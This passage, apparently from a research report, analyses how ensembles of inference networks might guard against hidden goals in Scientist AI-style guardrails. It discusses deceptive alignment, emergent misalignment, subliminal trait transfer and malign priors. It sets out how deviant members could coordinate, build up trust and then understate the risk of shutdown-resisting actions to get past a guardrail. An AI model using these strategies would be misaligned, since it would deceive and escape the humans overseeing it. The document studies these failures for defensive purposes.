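Developers could choose a loss that measures harm more directly. For each simulated action, the loss would be 1 if the guardrail approves the action and the simulation ends in harm, and 0 otherwise. Developers can compute this loss without knowing the target posterior, and a bound on it limits how often approved actions cause harm in the simulation. The average loss would not be zero even with exact probabilities, since a guardrail with a 1% limit rightly approves actions with a 0.5% risk.

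This bound would apply to deployment only if the actions there resemble those in the simulation. If no action is more than K times as common in deployment as in the simulation, the expected loss in deployment is at most K times as large. With K = 100, a bound of 0.007 becomes 0.7. An agent that searches for the guardrail's weaknesses could make an action billions of times as common, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. A useful bound on harm therefore needs a known limit on K, which the coverage requirement for Scientist AI does not provide because it sets no minimum for an individual hazard.

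The simulator must also include the relevant harm, and the bound must account for how errors combine, because expected loss does not distinguish scattered errors from coordinated ones.

One could instead try to bound the probability of dangerous networks directly, as LawZero's safety theorem does. The change-of-measure inequality gives such a bound without any test of the networks. If A is the set of dangerous networks, then

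ρ(A) ≤ (KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + ln 2) / ln(1/ρ₀(A))

If the prior is the distribution of freshly initialized networks and only 10^−20,000 of them are dangerous, as in the mental-health chatbot illustration, then with Dziugaite and Roy's divergence of 5,144, the probability of a dangerous network after training is at most 11%. If the dangerous fraction is 10^−2,000 instead, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. With a divergence of 5,144, training could produce only networks from a set whose prior probability is 10^−2,234, which is even smaller than that fraction.

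LawZero's theorem gives a much smaller number from the same fraction because it assumes a limit on how strongly training can favour dangerous networks over others with equal loss. PAC-Bayes theory does not provide that limit, because the divergence measures how far training has moved the weight distribution, regardless of whether it moved toward accurate networks or dangerous ones.

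## Whether members trained the same way share a hidden goal

If training sometimes produces a network with a hidden goal, an ensemble can limit the damage only if the other members don't make the same errors. The seed experiments described earlier measured how often networks share ordinary errors. Errors caused by a hidden goal would be more concentrated on questions where a wrong answer advances that goal.

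### Four things members can share

Suppose five members estimate the risk of an action that has a 5% chance of causing harm according to the target posterior. The guardrail blocks any action with an average estimate above 1%. The members could have any of these in common:

- **Having some hidden goal.** Three members have goals that the action would serve and return 0.5%. Two have goals that it would hinder and return 20%. The average is 8.3%, so the guardrail blocks the action.
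- **Having the same goal.** Every member's goal favours the action, but each deviates on a different occasion. If only one returns 0.5% this time, the average is 4.1%.
- **Acting on it in the same situations.** All five deviate when this action comes up, but in different ways. Two understate its risk, while three answer correctly here and overstate the risk of the safer alternative. The average for the action is 3.2%.
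- **Deviating in the same direction on the same query.** All five return 0.5%, and so does their average. The guardrail allows the action.

Only the last kind of sharing directly defeats the average, and it does not require a common goal. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments that self-preservation and seeking power help with almost any goal. Five networks with five different goals could therefore all understate the risk of an action that makes the system harder to shut down.

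### Deviating together without communicating

Separately trained networks can deviate together without exchanging messages if each computes the same thing from the same query. Suppose every member's hidden goal is to keep the present system in use, and the query asks how likely its replacement is to cause harm. Each member can infer that a high estimate would block the replacement.

Members can also start to deviate at the same time. A goal that distorted answers throughout training would raise the loss, so a goal that remains after training probably affects answers mainly on queries that training does not check. If the same feature distinguishes these queries for every member, such as a date later than any in the training data, the members will all start to deviate on the same query.

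Bengio and colleagues require their Predictor to be stateless, so it keeps no memory from one query to the next. This makes plans that extend over many queries harder to carry out, but it does not prevent members from deviating together on a query they all receive.

Some goals would make members disagree. If each network's goal is to be the one that developers keep, five members will give five different answers when asked which to keep. On most other questions, though, that goal might not make them disagree.

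### The effect of a common cause

Suppose each training run has a 5% chance of producing a network with a particular hidden goal, independently of the other runs. The probability that five runs all do so is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about three in ten million. Now suppose instead that there is a 4% chance that the recipe, meaning the data, architecture and objective, gives the goal to every run. If it does not, each run still has a 1% chance of acquiring the goal by itself. Then

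P(one run has the goal) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496

P(all five have it) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.04

The risk from a single run is almost the same in both cases, but the common cause makes the joint risk about 130,000 times as high. Adding more members would not lower the joint risk below 4%.

A single run cannot distinguish the two cases. If developers discovered the goal in one network, the probability that a second network also has it would be 5% with independent runs but 81% with the common cause. However, the ensemble is less likely to contain any network with the goal under the common cause (8.7%) than with independent runs (22.6%).

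Once the training recipe is fixed, runs with separate random seeds are independent. If LawZero's theorem guaranteed that the recipe produces a dangerous network with probability at most one in a million, the probability that five runs are all dangerous would be at most 10⁻³⁰. But the two numbers in that theorem, R_shell and C_bad, describe the initialization and the training procedure, so a mistake about either applies to every member. If developers are 96% confident in the theorem's assumptions, the remaining 4% is doubt about the recipe, and they cannot reduce it just by adding members.

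### Path dependence

Whether the training recipe or the random seed determines a network's goal is part of the broader question of how training shapes goals. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, considers two accounts of how training might produce a deceptively aligned network. Such a network performs well in training only because good performance protects some other goal until the network can act on it.

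If training is highly path-dependent, small differences during training lead to very different networks. A network first learns rough substitutes for the intended objective. In a video game where the coin is always at the right edge of the screen, for example, it may learn to move right. Later, once the network has learned how its training works, training may turn such a substitute into a long-term goal. The network then performs well in order to protect that goal, whatever it is, so training does little to change it further. If chance determines which substitute becomes the goal, members may all have hidden goals, but different ones.

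If training has low path dependence, all runs end at essentially the same simple solution, so members would probably have the same goal and act on it at the same time.

Hubinger saw evidence for both high and low path dependence. The differences among the BERT copies that McCoy's group studied suggest high path dependence. Networks that learn arithmetic suggest low path dependence, because they converge on the exact algorithm after a long period of apparently aimless training. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence and expected deception in either case.

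That expectation depends on the training objective being complicated. Hubinger thought predicting the world might be a simple enough objective for a network to learn directly, and guessed that training on prediction alone would not produce deception. So the argument is weaker for an inference network than for a system trained to please people or complete tasks.

Hubinger also mentions ensembling as a possible remedy if training favours deceptive networks by only about ten bits (a factor of about 1,000). But if path dependence is low, extra runs would mostly reproduce the same network.

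Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals depend on training history in a small setting. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, one for each of 108 sequences of one or two training stages. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Values learned in the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

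The order of the training stages clearly mattered, but it is part of the recipe, so it would affect every member trained the same way. The experiment had only one agent per sequence, so it does not show how much further difference the seed makes.

### Common data or accidents of training

Some researchers expect networks trained on the same data to develop the same goals. Bengio and colleagues write that training on human text plausibly leads networks to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. They want to prevent this by recording most text as a claim that someone made, so that the network treats expressions of goals as facts to explain. If this processing failed, every member trained on the resulting data would be exposed to the same fault.

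Others think a network's goals depend on chance details of its training run. Bengio and colleagues come close to this view for their own design, since they expect only accidental correlations to favour dangerous networks. But "accidental" here means that nobody intended the correlation, and an unintended correlation can still recur across runs. For example, if dangerous networks happened to lie in wide, flat regions of the loss and the optimizer favoured such regions, it would favour dangerous networks in every run.

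### Misaligned traits in copies of one base model

There is little direct evidence on hidden goals, but researchers have produced visible bad traits in many copies of the same model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, for instance, models praised dictators and recommended crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

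Researchers rarely measure how much this varies between runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset but uses only one seed for each. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeats fine-tuning with five seeds. In the most variable case, all five copies of a small Llama model were harmful, with harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

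Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule instead. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference between the runs, which suggests that this trait depends little on the path training takes in copies of one base model.

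The copies also resemble each other internally. For each copy, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the direction in its internal activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Directions from copies trained on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components responsible for misaligned answers in copies trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and found that three were among the top five in every copy. When they replaced the outputs of the financial copy's top five heads with the original model's, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%.

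Nadaf's experiments suggest that the similarity comes from the base model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a Qwen model process the same answers as if they were written by a reckless speaker, then by a cautious one. The differences between the model's activations in the two cases defined a small set of directions. When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. Every member of an ensemble of adapters would inherit this structure from the base model.

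Members might also act on a trait in the same situations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data in the base model's internal representation. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Copies with the same base model and similar training data should therefore tend to misbehave on the same prompts.

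Li and colleagues dispute that all misaligned copies converge on one direction. In one model, the similarity between copies trained on medical and financial advice was 0.77, but between copies trained on medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. In another model, rewriting the medical advice as code without changing its content lowered the similarity to the original version to 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from a copy trained on medical advice made that copy more misaligned, so a repair that works on one member could harm another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that apparently minor features of the data, such as the length of responses, strongly affected misalignment, and members trained on the same files share these features.

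### Traits passed on through training data

Members can also acquire a common trait from a network that generates their training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it write sequences of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the rest may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

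Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let θ₀ be the common starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, with Δ small. A small weight change δ alters the outputs on the training prompts by about Jδ, where J is a matrix. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

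Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the prompts are unrelated to the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of J, so the result no longer has to be positive.

Experiments with different base models have given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Qwen named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training on OLMo's numbers and 1.2% afterward. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million sequences written by a Qwen model. A student with the same base named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers after training. A Llama student did so in a few percent, after never naming them in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through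 Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer does not require the same starting weights, pretraining data, model size or architecture. A shared start seems to strengthen the effect but not to be necessary for it.

Nief's group considers the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found that the random seed for generating the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed for training the student. Several students trained on the same data would therefore tend to acquire the preference together or not at all.

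In the 2025 version of Scientist AI, the world model is the teacher. An ensemble of inference machines trained on its output could all inherit any hidden bias it had, most easily if they also started from its weights. But a preference for cats is much simpler than a goal that appears only on rare queries, and nobody has shown that training on numbers can transmit such a goal.

### Repeated training runs

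All these fine-tuning experiments start from existing base models, so they cannot show what a second base model would have been like. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models. The prompts on which their safety training failed correlated at 0.984 for models with the same base, 0.811 for models whose bases differed only in the pretraining seed, and 0.779 for models whose bases also differed in their pretraining data. A new pretraining run therefore reduced the overlap much more than new safety training did, though most of the overlap remained. Different pretraining data reduced it only slightly further.

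Larger models trained from different random seeds may end up more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked how far the predictions of such models diverged during pretraining. The predictions first became more alike, then moved apart. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with size, while the smaller ones never did. Convergence was weaker for rare words than for common ones. If the same holds for whole questions, large members could agree on common questions and still differ on rare ones.

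Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. They rewarded it only for solving the puzzles, not for admitting failure. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49% across runs, while the probability that a model admitted it had failed, when it had, ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten runs that continued from the same state saved halfway through training, and differed only in the later random sampling, still ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

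A control experiment suggests why. Feng and colleagues added the phrase "Thanks for the question" to some training examples without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, the model still followed that rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs.

A hidden goal that training neither rewards nor penalizes might also vary between runs, which would support the view that goals arise by chance in each run. If the goal helped the network score well, as in Hubinger's account of deception, training would favour it in every run, and the result would not apply. The result also concerns admitting failure, which is a habit of reporting, whereas a goal would have to shape many answers at once.

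### Changes that might reduce the correlation

The most obvious change to an ensemble of adapters is to use several base models. Chang's results suggest that even repeating pretraining on the same data with a new seed helps. A different architecture may help further, since traits passed weakly or not at all between Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Both changes are expensive, and neither removes causes in the data.

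Varying the training data between members is harder for inference networks than for chatbots. Members given different observations or different priors over theories approximate different posteriors, which accounts for some of their disagreement. Developers can still vary the simulated cases and the distribution of training queries. The target posterior stays the same as long as every distribution includes every query, but members trained on different distributions may neglect different queries. Training a separate world model for each member would also keep one model's bias from affecting all of them, though the world models might share a bias.

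The effect of changing the objective is less predictable. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models on two reward objectives, with three seeds for each, and the results differed more between runs than between objectives. Feng and colleagues made models admit failure more consistently by penalizing them for drifting from their starting behaviour on failed puzzles. This is useful if the starting model is honest, but if it already has a hidden goal, a similar penalty could preserve that goal in every member.

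Varying the members does not help if the problem lies in the posterior they are all trained to output. Bengio and colleagues mention that this posterior might explain the data through a hidden strategic actor, and that someone might manipulate the prior or the data to steer the system toward harm.

Developers could measure how much of the risk is shared by networks trained the same way. They could train networks from several random seeds for each of several recipes, then test every network for a harmless stand-in for a hidden goal. If the stand-in appears in all runs of some recipes and none of the others, the recipe is the cause. If it appears in a few runs of every recipe, chance is the more likely explanation. Training a hundred networks with one recipe would not show what happens with other recipes, because all hundred would share the same data, architecture and objective.

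## How far one deviant member can move the combined answer

If only one member of an ensemble has a hidden goal, the damage it can do depends on how the developers combine the answers. Under some rules, one member out of ten can change the result only slightly, whatever it returns. Under others, it can determine the result alone, either by returning an extreme number or by first predicting so well that it receives nearly all the weight.

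### Linear averages

Suppose K members have equal, fixed weights. One member deviates and returns d, while the honest members, whose answers are close to the target posterior, have a mean of m. The linear average is

Q̄ = ((K − 1)m + d) / K = m + (d − m) / K

Since d and m both lie between 0 and 1, the deviant member moves the average by at most 1/K. It makes an action look safest by returning 0, which makes the average m × (K − 1)/K.

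Suppose there are ten members and a guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.1. If the honest members return 0.2, one member returning 0 lowers the average to 0.18, and the guardrail still blocks the action. Five members returning 0 lower the average to exactly 0.1, and it takes six to bring it below the threshold, to 0.08.

The margin is smaller when the honest estimate is close to the threshold of 0.1. If nine honest members return 0.105 and one deviant returns zero, the average falls to 0.0945 and the guardrail allows the action. But one deviant in ten can get an action approved only if the honest members put the action's risk below 0.111, just above the threshold.

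A single member can raise a low estimate much more than it can lower one. If nine members return 0.1% and one returns 100%, the average is 10.1%. With a 1% limit, that member could block every safe action.

This also creates a weakness in Bengio and colleagues' formal rule if developers apply it to averaged probabilities. The rule compares the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds by 0.5 or more. Nine honest members each return a 0.2% probability of harm for release and 0.1% for withholding, an increase of about 0.69 in log-odds, which would block the answer. One deviant member returns 0% for release and 100% for withholding. The averages become 0.18% and 10.1%, so releasing appears far safer than withholding, and the guardrail allows the release. Developers could prevent this by calculating the increase separately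 for each member and taking the median.

### Log-odds, medians and trimmed means

A linear average barely distinguishes a member that returns 0.001 from one that returns 0.000001. Developers who care about such differences might average the log-odds instead and convert the result back to a probability. The log-odds of 0.2 are −1.386 and those of 0.000001 are −13.816, so nine honest members and one deviant give

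(9 × (−1.386) − 13.816) / 10 = −2.629

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.067, so the guardrail allows the action. Log-odds have no lower limit, so one member can bring the combined answer arbitrarily close to zero. In this example, the guardrail allows the action if that member's answer is below about 0.00008.

Developers could treat every answer below 0.01 as 0.01. One deviant would then lower the result only to 0.154, and it would take three to bring it below 0.1. But the guardrail could no longer report a risk below 1%.

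The median ignores extreme answers. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. The table compares the four rules for ten members. In the middle columns, honest members return 0.2 and deviants return 0.000001. In the last column nobody deviates, but only three members have learned about a hazard, so those three return 0.9 and the other seven return 0.001.

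| Rule | One deviant | Three deviants | Six deviants | Three members detect a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.23 |

The median resists deviants best as long as they are a clear minority, but it also ignores an honest minority that is right. That is a serious drawback for inference networks, because training may cover a rare hazard so thinly that only a few members learn it. The linear average and the trimmed mean would both block the action in the last column.

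### Reweighted mixtures

All of these rules ignore how well each member has predicted in the past. A reweighted mixture takes this into account. After each outcome y, Bayes' rule multiplies every member's weight by the probability it gave to y, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

new π_m = π_m Q_m(y | x) / Σ_j π_j Q_j(y | x)

If two coin networks start with equal weights and return 0.79 and 0.89, a head changes their weights to 0.47 and 0.53.

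This update comes with a strong guarantee. Multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave to each outcome in a sequence. Each step's denominator in the weight update equals the mixture's own prediction for that step, so these factors cancel. With equal starting weights, what remains is

Π_t Q̄_t(y_t) = (1/K) Σ_m Π_t Q_m(y_t) ≥ (1/K) Π_t Q_best(y_t)

The inequality holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking negative logarithms gives

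total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of the best member + ln K

For ten members, ln K is about 2.3 nats, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The mixture's total log loss therefore never exceeds the best member's by more than about 2.3 nats, even over a billion queries and however the outcomes are generated. If the members start with unequal weights, the bound is ln(1/w) instead of ln K, where w is the best member's starting weight.

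The same update can let a deviant member dominate the mixture. Suppose the deviant member is one of ten and predicts better than the others by 0.01 nats per query. After 1,000 queries its advantage is 10 nats, so its weight relative to each of the others has grown by a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and it has 99.96% of the total weight. If it returns 0 for a dangerous action and the honest members return 0.2, the mixture returns about 0.00008.

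The bound on total loss permits this. Through the first 1,000 queries, the mixture's total loss is 2.3 nats above the deviant's, while each honest member's is 10 nats above it. If the action then causes harm, the mixture loses another 9.4 nats and each honest member loses 1.6. The totals are 11.7 and 11.6, so the mixture ends only 0.1 nats behind the best honest member, because the deviant's earlier accuracy offsets almost all of the error. The bound limits a sum, in which one disastrous answer can count for as much as a thousand slightly inaccurate ones. Because loss is measured in nats, a wrong forecast about a coin can also add as much to the total as a wrong forecast about a catastrophe.

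A deviant that returns exactly 0 loses all its weight once harm occurs, but one that returns 0.001 loses much less. In this example the mixture would return about 0.0011 and the guardrail would approve the action. If harm followed, the deviant would still have 92% of the weight. On a second action of the same kind, the mixture would return 0.016, and the guardrail would approve that too. The deviant's weight would fall to 6% only after harm occurred a second time. If the first action caused no harm, which is more likely at a risk of 20%, the deviant would gain weight because it had given harm a lower probability.

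Developers could cap the weight of any single member. With a cap of 30%, a deviant that returns 0 can lower an honest estimate of 0.2 only to 0.14. However, the ln K guarantee no longer holds under a cap, because the mixture can't put nearly all its weight on the best member.

### Selecting one member or combining several

Even when no member has a hidden goal, this update concentrates the weight on the single best member, as in Masegosa's analysis. Minka (*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, 2002) explains that the update assumes exactly one hypothesis generated all the data. The weights express uncertainty about which one it was, and this uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Minka therefore calls the method "soft model selection". If one classifier has an error rate of 20% and another has 19.99%, the second will eventually have all the weight.

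Minka uses three overlapping circles to illustrate the loss of accuracy. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is one hypothesis, which assigns every point inside it to class "o". An equal vote of the three is always right. Bayesian averaging instead shifts toward the topmost circle, which fits the data slightly better than the others, and becomes less accurate as the training set grows.

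Minka's remedy, known as stacking, is to apply Bayes' rule to weighted combinations of the hypotheses instead of to the individual hypotheses. On the circle problem, stacking converges to the equal vote. For the two coin networks at 0.79 and 0.89, the best combination gives about 49% of the weight to the first and 51% to the second, and more data would only make these shares more precise.

A deviant with a stacking weight of π can pull the combined estimate no lower than 1 − π times the honest members' estimate, so a deviant with 49% of the weight can roughly halve it. This assumes the weights are non-negative and add up to one. *Model Averaging Is Better Than Model Selection* describes such weights as usual but says a different total may predict better in some cases, such as when no true model exists.

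Stacking keeps several members only when their combination predicts better than any single member on the data used to choose the weights. If a deviant is more accurate than the honest members on that data, and including them doesn't improve on its predictions, stacking also gives the deviant nearly all the weight.

### Malign hypotheses in a universal prior

The same danger appears in an idealized theory of prediction, where the members are computer programs. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, includes every program that outputs a string of symbols and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ. Conditioning on observations reweights this infinite mixture. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any ℓ-bit program by at most about 0.69ℓ nats, plus a constant that depends on the scale of the weights, so it predicts nearly as well as the best short program.

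In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of these programs could be malign. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve there. They could work out that people in other universes use the universal prior to make decisions, and that the prior includes the program simulating their own universe. To gain influence, they would make that program's output match our observations, which gives the program weight. At an important decision they would output a false prediction that serves their goals.

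Xu estimates that such a universe takes few bits to describe. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, fit in a few bytes. The program might need 16 bytes once it includes a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output, and Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. The observations of someone facing an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes, so any program that reproduces them is far longer.

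The beings could also focus on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours theirs, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all other cases could give the beings the equivalent of a 30 to 40 bit advantage over programs that do not single out such decisions.

Scientist AI's prior also favours short theories, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to expect theories with hidden goals to have little weight. Describing an agent with goals takes extra bits, and ten extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024. Adding the agent also risks making the theory fit the data less well. The network that approximates the inference has limited computation, so using some of it for long-term plans would make its predictions worse elsewhere. They added that this threat needs more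 research.

A penalty in the prior applies only once. A theory that predicted better by 0.01 nats per query would offset a ten-bit penalty (about 6.9 nats) in about 700 queries. The reply therefore depends mainly on the claim that goals reduce accuracy.

Xu disputes the claim about description length, arguing that the program doesn't have to spell out the strategy of predicting well and deviating later. The simulated beings would arrive at that strategy by reasoning, so it adds no bits beyond those that describe their universe. They would also have a reason to predict accurately until they deviate, and until then their program would fit the data as well as an honest one.

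Limited computation is a stronger reply to the malign-prior argument for Scientist AI than for the universal prior, which ignores how long a program runs. No real system has nearly enough computation to simulate a universe until life evolves. Bengio and colleagues expect their approximate inference to favour theories that take little computation to use, which works against such simulations. But a theory could still attribute the data to a strategic agent without simulating the agent's whole history. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument does not depend on the universal prior.

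Critics also doubt that the simulated beings could deliberately influence the program's output. Nothing inside their universe shows which of its features the program outputs, so the beings could not know what to change. Defenders answer that the beings could try changing many plausible features at once. A benign program that predicts our observations must also specify which tiny part of its universe to read, so the difficulty is not unique to malign programs.

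In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), at first sceptical of the argument, now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. The argument requires a great deal, including a simple universe where life evolves fairly early and whose inhabitants care strongly about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested limiting the length and running time of the programs, since the mixture's total prediction error would still be bounded. Another replied that a program with goals can also have a very low total error and choose when to make its few mistakes. The ln K bound has the same weakness, but a mixture of programs has far more members that could exploit it.

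### A learner that asks when its models disagree

Averages and mixtures always produce an answer, but the learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) can ask for help instead. It imitates a human demonstrator by keeping a posterior over models of how that person acts, which it updates only on actions the person chose.

At each step, the learner ranks the models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the first three qualify. The fourth does not, since 0.01/1 is less than 0.05. The learner then takes each action a with the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and asks the person with the probability left over:

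P(act alone and choose a) = min over top models of π(a)

q = 1 − Σ_a min over top models of π(a)

Suppose two models predict what a driver does at an amber light. One gives 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to driving on, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability any model gives it, and asks the rest of the time. It therefore brakes with probability 0.5, drives on with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. Now add a deviant model that gives probability 1 to the driver swerving into a wall. Every action now has probability zero under at least one model, so the learner always asks. If the driver then brakes, the deviant model's posterior weight drops to zero.

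As long as the true model is in the top set, the learner is never more likely to take an action without asking than the person would be to choose it. If the learner asks with probability q, the total probability of any action, including when the person chooses it, is at most (1 + q) times the person's. One correct model in the top set is enough for this, however much weight the deviants have, whereas an average needs a majority of honest members, or at least a good margin, to resist deviants.

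Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model is always in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also show that the learner asks less and less often. With |A| possible actions and query probability q_t at step t,

E[Σ_t q_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

An infinite sum can stay below a finite number only if its terms shrink toward zero. Other theorems show that the learner's behaviour converges to the person's when the true model stays in the top set, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the person remain unlikely under the learner. Earlier theory on imitation required an environment that restarts after a mistake, but these results do not.

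The bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the top set with probability at least 99%, but the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which is too large to help predict when the questions become rare. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on the prior weight a weakness and suggest letting the person act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the learner takes over.

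The simulated example went much better than the bounds suggest. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent's choices, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. For one recommendation, the top models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the learner chose it without asking for help with probability 0.11, the lowest of these.

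The theorems assume that the true model is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, and that they have no general advice for estimating the true model's prior weight, which developers need to choose α. Inference networks are almost always misspecified, so they do not meet the assumption.

The rule would also need changes before a guardrail could use it. If two members estimate the risk of an action at 0.5% and 5%, the lowest probabilities are 0.5% for harm and 95% for no harm. The guardrail would then ask for help with only the remaining 4.5% probability, even though the two estimates are on opposite sides of a 1% limit. It would need to ask whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of its limit.

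A deviant model can also still influence when the learner defers to a human. This could be dangerous if, for example, a car hands control to its driver in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. If a million deviant models each disagree at a different moment, they can cause a million interruptions.

Cohen presented the work to AI safety researchers in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a way to limit what a model with its own goals could achieve. One researcher objected that the guarantee comes from tracking a huge set of models, while practical training is a local search. Gradient descent changes one network step by step and returns whichever good solution is easiest to find. If that network is deceptive, having a correct one elsewhere in the space does not help.

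Another participant suggested that training from many random starting points might approximate the top set. The objector doubted this, because networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Cohen expected that a sufficiently capable search would cover any model a person could think of, even if it did not examine every possibility. For an ensemble trained with one recipe, the dispute is about whether any member would be honest when the others deviate. If all of them deviate together, their answers match, so no disagreement triggers a query.

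## Using the most cautious estimate of harm across members

A guardrail could act on the highest risk estimate from any member of an ensemble, instead of asking for help when members disagree. If one member puts the risk of an action at 5% and the others put it at 0.1%, the guardrail uses 5%. A single honest member can then stop a dangerous action, even if all the others have hidden goals. However, the rule can also block a safe action if just one member overestimates the risk, and it gives no protection if every member understates it.

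### Three cautious rules

The strictest rule uses the highest estimate among the members. A milder one uses a high quantile, such as the second-highest of ten estimates. A third adds a multiple of the spread to the average:

cautious estimate = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

The table applies these rules, and the plain average, to ten members. The guardrail blocks any action with a result above 1%.

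| Rule | Risk is 5%; one member returns 0%, nine return 5% | Risk is 0.1%; one returns 50%, nine return 0.1% | Risk is 5%; one returns 5%, nine return 0.1% | Risk is 5%; all ten return 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Highest estimate | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Second-highest estimate | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 7.5% | 35% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

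In the second and third cases, nine members return 0.1% and one returns a higher number. The higher number is wrong in the second case and right in the third, but the guardrail cannot distinguish the two cases. Using the second-highest estimate discards the higher number both times, which avoids the false alarm but misses the hazard. In the last case the spread is zero, and every rule allows the action.

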